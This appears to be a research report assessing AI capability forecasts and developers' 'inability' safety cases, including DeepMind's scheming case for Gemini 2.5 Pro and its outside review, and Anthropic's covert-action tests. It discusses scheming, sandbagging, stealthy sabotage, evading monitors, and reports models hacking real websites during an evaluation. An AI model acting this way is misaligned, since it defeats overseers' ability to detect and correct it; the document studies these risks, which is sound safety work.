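Even these ranges are too narrow, because they account for the small number of cases but not for how people came to remember them. The rule also treats the claims as independent, but LeCun made four of the twelve, all from much the same theory of what language models lack. Those four carry less information than claims from four people with different theories.

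### Missed deadlines

AI's better-known failed predictions were too optimistic. In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and computers would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of progress in 1978.

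Armstrong and colleagues analyzed 95 forecasts, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the forecast. The forecasts that had already failed looked much like those still open, and experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did.

Muehlhauser examined a version of this collection with 65 individual forecasts and advised against drawing strong conclusions from it. About 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had social ties to some of these people, and they might have found quite different forecasts if they had searched other networks.

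Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years. Muehlhauser suggested that most early AI scientists may have been more skeptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it.

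Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an unsigned online list, has one failed prediction from each of 23 people. Of these, 22 expected something too soon, and the other, from Dreyfus, set no deadline. The list includes only failed predictions, so it can't give a failure rate. Because a claim of "never" has no deadline to miss, the list also can't show whether people more often expect something too soon or wrongly say it will never happen.

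The relevant evidence about a claimed ceiling is the record of other claims of "never", and that record is short. AI experts' bad predictions in general, which people sometimes cite as a reason to trust no claimed ceiling, don't support that conclusion because they include errors about timing. Simon was wrong about when a computer would become chess champion, while Dreyfus was wrong about whether computers could get far in chess. Deep Blue's victory came thirty years after Simon's deadline and refuted Dreyfus too. If anything, a missed deadline is slight evidence that the task is harder than the optimists thought, as the skeptics had been saying.

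People who make either kind of prediction get poor feedback. Armstrong and colleagues reviewed research on expertise and found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A prediction that AI will do something by 1967 may not be settled until 1967, and a prediction that it never will can be proved wrong but not confirmed.

### Why the claims failed

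The ten failures under the loose rule had three main causes.

The most common reason these claims failed, in five cases, was that someone found a new method. Backpropagation made many-layered networks trainable, and networks that learn from data later replaced earlier methods in translation and driving. A new kind of training then enabled language models to reason through olympiad problems and ARC puzzles. Most of the people who made these claims were right about the methods they knew but assumed that nobody would find a better one.

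Greater scale accounts for three failures. Faster hardware did much to take hand-written chess programs past Dreyfus's limit, and GPT-3, a bigger GPT-2, got most of Marcus's examples right. LeCun's table example fits less well, because a text-trained model might already have answered it correctly on the day of the interview. This kind of failure should be the easiest to foresee, because it only requires asking, as Papert did, what a much bigger computer could do.

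The other two failures came mainly from weak elicitation. Lampinen's models handled nested grammar when the prompt included a few examples, though they were also larger than those tested earlier. GPT-4.1 mini solved the Tower of Hanoi with the help of voting software.

Two other causes don't explain any row in the table, but they often make an ordinary report of failure look like a ceiling. One is a faulty test, such as the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Bowman describes a subtler version, in which people write questions while interacting with a model and keep only the ones it gets wrong. The model then scores zero on the finished test however able it is, and similar models also score badly. Talmor and colleagues (2020) nevertheless cited results from a test built this way as evidence that language models ignore negation.

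### Old models and general conclusions

The other cause is that people state results from old models as facts about all models. Bowman showed how this happened with a well-known 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added text to reading passages that fooled leading systems but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary questions and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered questions. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited the experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

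Bowman also looked at ten papers on pretrained language models, chosen at random from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. The lag mattered because models had changed so much. On a test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have run with almost the same code, got 96% right.

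Bowman accepted that careful analysis takes time and that hype does harm too. He asked authors who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

Studies still lag behind the newest models, although the lag may have shortened. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. Thirty-five of the 40 studies included at least one model family that already had a public successor, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide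 range of subjects and coded them alone, so the figures describe only these 40 studies.

Iacono contrasts two ways of reporting a result. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" covers only the model tested, while "Large language models achieve 68%" also covers untested models.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used an AI model to classify 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. They estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. They also compared the best model each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure is rough because most papers gave no test date, so they had to estimate it. Among the 746 compared papers that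 gave a date, the gap was about a third as large.

Papers with negative conclusions did not use detectably weaker models than papers with positive ones. But testing an older model is a bigger problem for a negative conclusion, because newer models can usually do what older ones could and may also succeed where those failed. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so their audit can't show how many of the reported failures would disappear with a current model.

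## How is an inability safety case built, and how did one fare under outside review?

Developers can test their newest models before release, so their inability arguments can avoid the delay that affects published studies. But they still have to show that a model's failure on a set of tests means it could not cause serious harm. The template by Goemans and colleagues breaks this inference into steps for cyberattacks. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a team of outside reviewers later spent three months looking for flaws in it.

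### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

The template starts from the objective of showing that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk. A full safety case would have other branches for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control over the AI. The assumption at this step is that the branches cover every major risk and that the combined risk is still acceptable.

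The cyber branch then divides into conventional attacks, which use techniques people already understand, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. This part of the template depends on the developer noticing harm and responding in time, so it isn't really an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm might come too fast, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues object that the template lists evidence for its claim about novel attacks but gives no argument connecting the two. They are right, since even a monitoring plan good enough to detect a new kind of attack is no reason to think that the system couldn't help with one.

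For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each name an attacker, a route to harm and a target. In the template's main example, a "technical non-expert" finds and exploits weaknesses in software to attack critical national infrastructure such as energy or water supply. The non-expert might be a data analyst who knows little about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has the same money and time but also one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that the AI system cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

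There are seven tiers of attacker, ending with well-resourced nation states, and many possible routes and targets. To keep the work manageable, the developer can test only the "easiest" risk models, those requiring the least sophisticated abilities. This assumes that a system which can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, which isn't always a safe assumption. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers of a later model found that it could save time for technically trained users on chemical and biological tasks, but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. Saving time falls far short of making a weapon possible, but a developer who tested only novices would have missed it.

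Testers can't try an AI system on a real power grid, so they need proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of "capture the flag" challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Each challenge hides a string of characters in a computer system, and success means finding the string, so scoring is automatic. The testers also need baseline scores for people who have only a search engine. Suppose that non-experts solve 8 of 40 challenges and apprentices solve 20 (these figures are invented, since the template gives none). The claim about the non-expert then becomes that the AI system doesn't raise a non-expert's score to 20.

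This substitution assumes that the challenges predict success against real infrastructure and that a score of 20 marks the level at which help becomes dangerous. Goemans and colleagues warn that volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than criminals, and that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on.

Next the developer chooses the evaluation settings. In a human uplift experiment, non-experts attempt the challenges with the AI system's help. In an automated evaluation, an agent built on the system works alone or with occasional hints from a person. A human uplift experiment isn't enough by itself, because a data analyst who can program might build an agent that does better than the analyst would with a chatbot. The developer has to assume that the chosen settings cover the ways this attacker would use the system.

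The last step is the result. Suppose the best score in any setting is 12 out of 40, well short of the apprentices' 20. The developer must still show that the attacker could not score much higher than 12. The template allows for two reasons a score might be too low: "prosaic underelicitation", where the testers didn't try as hard as the attacker could, and sandbagging, where the system underperforms on purpose.

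How hard the testers must try depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think that limited effort may be enough for less sophisticated attackers, although these attackers can also download tools written by experts. For the most capable attackers, testers should use the best methods known, including fine-tuning, and continue until further work brings little improvement. Fine-tuning on correct solutions is also the template's main defense against sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for methods that the testers miss. If the more thorough testing raised the score from 12 to 17, the system would still be below the apprentices, but a developer who had set the threshold at 15 could no longer use the argument. Goemans and colleagues give no support for one assumption at this step, that underelicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons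 for a score to be too low.

The template treats every claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in future. That would matter because if a case needed five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The cyber template is about people misusing an AI system. Google DeepMind's case, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The case is meant to show that a model used inside the company could not cause severe harm even if it had such aims. DeepMind therefore did not have to show that Gemini's aims were good, which would have been harder.

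The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, being able to use those facts, and seeking out new ones.

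For the first premise, DeepMind considered sabotage of code, research and decisions. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

The second premise rests on tests. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did about the same, solving 1 of 4 and 3 of 11, respectively.

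The second premise has some redundancy because it holds if the model lacks either ability. Suppose the tests make someone 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that the model lacks at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. But both judgements come from the same kind of test, so they could be wrong together, for example if the model were sandbagging. The chance could then be as low as 80%.

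The redundancy also doesn't make the first premise more likely to be true. Someone who is only 70% sure that a schemer needs both abilities can't get more than 70% confidence from this argument, however badly the model does on the tests.

### What the reviewers found

The review appeared in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. They used Assurance 2.0, a method of building and checking safety cases that co-author Robin Bloomfield had helped develop. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's natural bias toward its own product.

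The reviewers praised the clear argument, the thoughtful tests, and DeepMind's release of the tests for others to use. The case was unusually open for a developer's public justification about its structure and some of its possible defeaters, and without that openness there would have been little to review. For a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported gains on the misalignment tests and said the model was too inconsistent to reach the threshold, but gave no details, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

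Many of the reviewers' complaints concerned what the top-level claim covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and surrounding software. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case was supposed to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but it had no measurable expiry condition, meaning an event after which the argument must be renewed or dropped. That was a serious gap because the developer is always trying to improve situational awareness and planning, which make a product more useful.

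The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the first premise. DeepMind had supported it with the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing "threat modelling and examples", but they found neither in the paper. They offered two examples of their own:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses in Britain alone were $2 billion or more.
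- On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. It sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Nobody at either company needed stealth. CrowdStrike is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is not, because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm. DeepMind could reasonably reply that although a mistake occasionally gets past the checks, a saboteur couldn't count on this happening. But that reply weakens the claim from "cannot" to "rarely can", and DeepMind would then need evidence of how often ordinary oversight fails.

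For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the more important claims that it lacks these abilities in deployment. A model without the abilities would fail the tests, but so might one whose abilities appear only when it has memory, better tools or more information about its surroundings. The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought any figures would be too subjective.

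The reviewers also counted only about three distinct tests among the 11 situational awareness challenges, because nine depended on the model noticing the same kind of obstacle. Of the five stealth challenges, they thought two gave real support to DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case doesn't establish its conclusion, not that the model will cause harm.

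- **The tests can't bear the weight.** DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging. In other industries, systems that could cause severe harm may have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can do that by testing behavior alone.
- **The oversight is an assumption.** DeepMind didn't specify who would check the model's work or who could stop it. The comparison with employees also ignores the fact that AI systems work faster, produce more than people can read, and share the same flaws across many copies.
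- **Testing the product isn't enough.** Aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organization, such as how it controls changes and whether safety staff can overrule commercial ones. DeepMind's case had none.

The comparison with other industries is harsh, since probably no AI developer could meet a one-in-a-billion standard, and the reviewers accepted that the gaps reflect the state of the field. Some of their other objections matter less because they concern the rules of the reviewers' own notation. People in the field already knew about the gap described in the third counter-case, since the AI Security Institute had said that a full safety case would need arguments about safety culture and staff training. The objections to the first premise are the most damaging, because developers couldn't answer them with better test scores.

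Most of these problems weren't hard to find. The reviewers first read the case alone, and between them they noticed many of the points that the structured analysis later developed.

### Was it ever meant to justify a release?

The reviewers held the case to the standard of a real deployment decision, but they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one, and it may have been a research exercise. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the capability thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The company's report on Gemini 3 Pro likewise sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk in the stealth and situational awareness tests, because research on them is at an early stage.

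If the work was research, it is unfair to fault DeepMind for leaving out a formal list of hazards or a target failure rate. But *Gemini 2.5* put the stealth and situational awareness scores in the same table as the results on weapons and cyberattacks, and concluded from the whole table that the model was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". Readers could reasonably take the scheming tests as part of the basis for that conclusion.

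### Removing the inability branch

In August 2026 some of the same people tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for a different purpose, as engineers often do with a supplier's safety case when they buy a component. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

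RobotCorp needed a much stricter claim. The agent's chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months had to be below 1 in 10,000, and unacceptable harm included a single death or a loss of more than $10 million. The team allotted half of this risk to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming. That left 1 in 40,000 for scheming, a figure that a case about billion-dollar harms inside Google could not support.

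An inability argument is supposed to hold without any safeguards, but DeepMind's first premise depends on oversight, because a model needs stealth only if it is being overseen. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggested that the inability case was arguably a control case. A customer who buys Gemini gets the model without the reviewers and monitoring at Google that the argument relies on.

Barrett and colleagues first kept DeepMind's argument as one of three supports, alongside physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. They listed 18 defeaters to the whole case, 11 of which concerned inability. Many of these would have defeated the case if it had rested on inability alone. They concluded that there was "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and said a future version would do so. They thought a genuine inability case would be very useful to companies like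 RobotCorp, but that such arguments would probably stop being viable for the most capable systems.

This recommendation is about a fictional company. Removing the inability branch takes out a weak argument, but the remaining case is not yet strong. Its control branches are so far only a plan, and nearly every item of evidence for the checks on code is marked "to be gathered". The team even changed the decision the case was meant to support, from whether to use the agent to whether to keep paying for work on the controls.

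The new plan still depends on the agent being unable to do certain things. It assumes that the agent writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, so it does not rely on the agent lacking skill. Instead, it relies on the agent having no permission to alter the systems that check its code, and on the robots having physical limits that no software can override. Feakins and colleagues found design decisions of this kind missing from AI safety cases. An engineer can inspect a permission or a physical limit directly instead of inferring it from tests that the agent failed.

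## How long have developers' own inability claims lasted?

Google DeepMind wrote out its scheming case as an argument, which is rare. Most developers make their inability claims in a line or table of a system card, the document a company publishes with a new model, by reporting that the model did not reach a capability threshold. A company may stop making such a claim because somebody has shown that a new model has the ability, or because it can no longer rule the ability out and adds safeguards without knowing whether the model needs them. It may also rewrite the threshold, so that a model "below" it can do more than before.

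Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel types of weapons. The worry with known types is that a model helps people with little training, and with novel types that it helps experts.

| Ability and developer | Last claim before the change | What followed | Kind of change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule it out | 3 months |
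| Known weapons, OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | "High" rating for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Could not rule it out | 3 months |
| Known weapons, Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Could not rule it out | 2 months |
| Cyberattack, OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Could not rule it out | 2 months |
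| Cyberattack, Anthropic | Only implied, by the general release of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Model shown able | 2 months |
| Novel weapons, Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New wording, reported August 2026 | Threshold rewritten | 4 months |
| Automated AI research, Anthropic | Risk Report, August 2026, under a threshold rewritten by July | Company "may imminently meet" the threshold, November 2026 | Rewritten, then in doubt | 3 months |
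| Covert action, Anthropic | Risk Report, August 2026 | Nothing yet | Still standing | – |

The gaps are short partly because companies renew these claims with every model, so the last one is never very old when it lapses. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities dates from September 2023, so the company kept up its claim about known weapons for about twenty months. The change in May 2025 meant only that Anthropic couldn't make the same claim about its next model, and didn't refute what it had said about Claude Sonnet 3.7.

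### "We can no longer rule it out"

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards, writing that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It had earlier judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but warned at the time that models in the near future might.

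In a later post on biological risk, Anthropic said the model's better test results meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons. In one trial, people planning a weapons project with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. Anthropic considered that low enough to keep the risk acceptable, but too high to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The inability claim therefore lapsed before the measured help reached the level Anthropic considered dangerous, as a safety margin is meant to ensure.

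OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product rated "High" for biological risk. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm with a known kind of weapon. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

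On OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, the agent did about as well as o3, which the company had rated below "High" in April. The new rating therefore probably reflected caution about where the "High" threshold was more than a jump in the model's abilities. The next month's GPT-5 system card repeated the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word, so OpenAI still hadn't settled the question.

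In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with these weapons, and released it with extra safeguards. In November, the company reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached the critical level that the early warning is meant to precede. An early warning is weaker than a finding that a model is dangerous, and a company can go back to claiming inability after issuing a warning.

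These precautionary decisions don't count as failed inability claims, because no one showed that the models could cause the harm. Anthropic said that acting early let it develop and test its safeguards before it needed them. But once a company has applied safeguards, it has less reason to find out whether the model needs them, so the question can stay open indefinitely.

The argument now depends on the safeguards, so they also have to work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover a large body of contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic's argument for ordinary users had come to rely on controls instead of the model's inability, but for eleven months these contractors had the model without the main control.

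Anthropic's claim about known weapons lapsed in May 2025, but it still made an inability claim about more serious help. In the same announcement, it said that it had ruled out the need for the next, still stricter level of protection.

### Cyberattack

Companies disagree about which cyberattack ability matters. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares its members' thresholds. Amazon's is helping a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable new flaws. One of Meta's is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Google DeepMind's is help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's. Several thresholds also depend on whether help is "significant" or "material", and the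 Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves what counts.

In mid-2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biology but not for cyberattacks. It first gave a "High" cyberattack rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. This was again a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

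Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview is the only change in the table that followed a demonstrated ability. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company judged the model so good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws that it gave the model only to selected defenders. They would use it to secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing.

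The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while access to Claude Mythos 5 is more limited. Since both configurations use the same model, the case for releasing Fable 5 to the public was that its safeguards would hold.

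Weaker models had meanwhile been useful to attackers. In a threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Mythos class. Anthropic argues that commentators worry too much about AI developing new exploits, and that the greater risk is attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack. Nearly all the companies in the Forum's comparison treat the discovery of unknown flaws as a major warning sign. A model far less capable than that can still make ordinary crime easier, so an inability claim about new exploits leaves out much of the actual misuse.

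### A new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's claim about novel weapons still held for Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, lists the weaknesses the company cited: the model over-engineered its plans, set poor priorities and was worse than a specialist at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. In an Anthropic trial, people also used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and credible enough to carry out.

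By August the threshold had changed from whether a model could "significantly help" with novel weapons to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's models, by the company's own account, may already give significant help without meeting the new threshold. Anthropic would therefore have found it hard to claim again in August that its models could not significantly help, but it could still report that they were below the new threshold.

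The April evidence fits the new wording better than the old. A model that can't tell a good plan from a bad one cannot replace an expert, but it may still give a lot of help to a team whose experts can sort the plans. This is some reason to think the change clarified what Anthropic had already been testing. The new wording also means that a model can be more dangerous than it could in April and still be reported as "threshold not crossed".

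In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change. He thought substitution was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering no others. He expects that when a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepted that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones, but he wanted a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold. Thresholds were originally meant to commit a company in advance to a response, and that commitment loses its force if the company can revise the condition once a model meets it.

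The change was part of a longer move away from fixed thresholds. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February, it had already found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Models could pass the available biology tests, but passing them wasn't strong evidence of high risk. The new version put less weight on deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on judging overall risk, according to *Section 2*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card. Judging overall risk may well describe the danger better, but it gives outsiders no clear point at which to say that a claim has failed.

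### Automated AI research

Companies watch for automated AI research because models that speed up AI development could outpace every other safety measure. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. In a pilot report published that October, Anthropic (2025) judged Claude Opus 4 to be below this threshold, using evidence only up to August. The report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released by the time it was published.

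With Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic stopped relying on that judgement to comply with its policy. It prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective view of the model's abilities, and put that risk at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic still argued in its February Risk Report that the danger from automated research was low. In May, the AI testing organization METR (2026) judged that the Risk Report did not adequately support this conclusion, and found flaws in the survey of Anthropic staff used as evidence.

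Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, sets out its new threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions:

1. The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
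2. The likely cause is AI doing the research, and not extra computing power or other inputs.

This threshold applies to a company's rate of progress, so a model cannot stay below it by failing a test, whether through weak elicitation or on purpose. But the warning may come only after the acceleration has begun, and outsiders can't check whether the threshold has been crossed without the company's private data.

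In August Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company was less confident in this than before because its models were close to the maximum score on its task-based tests. One test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers still left some room for higher scores. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on it, Mythos Preview 54.8%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%.

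Less than three months later, in its filing for a public share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published two assessments in the same week, after the company gave it extensive access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the main estimate, that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

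Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risk was low from the models as of July 15, the date the August report describes, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's claim was already false when it was published.

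An estimate centered on two, with a range from well below two to well above it, is about what one would expect just below the line or just above it, so it can't settle the question. The public also can't weigh most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure, so better tests may not resolve the uncertainty soon.

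### Which claims still stand?

The claim about novel weapons still stands, under its new wording. Anthropic repeated it for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after both expert and automated tests.

Meta made an older claim after a trial in which its Llama 3 model gave no significant help to people planning a chemical or biological attack, whether or not they had some training. Because Meta released the model for anyone to download, the claim has to hold indefinitely, and the trial could not cover the tools and further model training that people have added since.

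Anthropic's longest-running inability claim that still stands concerns covert action, which means undermining the checks on a model without being noticed. The wording has softened as the models have improved. In October 2025 the claim, as reported in a review by METR (2025), was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. In April 2026 Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out complex covert tasks. By August its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The October claim ruled out an ability in one model, whereas the August claim is a judgement of probability that allows for moderate covert capabilities. Expressing more doubt is honest, but it also makes the claim easier to maintain.

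*Covert Capabilities*, a summary of the April tests, contains some of the evidence. Testers gave each model a password to keep secret while an investigator questioned it for more than a hundred turns. Claude Opus 4.6 had still kept the password secret about 20% of the time after 120 turns, but Mythos Preview had almost always revealed it by turn 80. On this test, the more capable model was worse at concealment. On two tests of sabotage, the rates of undetected success were 5.4% and 1.2%. Even at the higher rate, a model would fail more than 17 times for every success, and each failure would be a chance to catch it.

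Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document, makes the absence of strong covert abilities the first of eight claims in its case on misalignment. The support again comes from tests, this time of four skills: reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of written reasoning, disguising actions, and choosing when to act. Anthropic lists four limitations:

- Models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.
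- Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.
- Some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

The first three are defeaters for the covert-action claim, and Anthropic accepts that if this claim is false, many of the other claims fail too. Mowshowitz thought it was probably true for now, but he was skeptical of the evidence. He pointed to an embarrassing lapse in Anthropic's own testing, when models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The lapse shows that a model may not need to hide very well, which weakens any argument that starts from the skill a model would need to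 escape notice. It doesn't show that the models can hide, since nothing suggests that they tried to.

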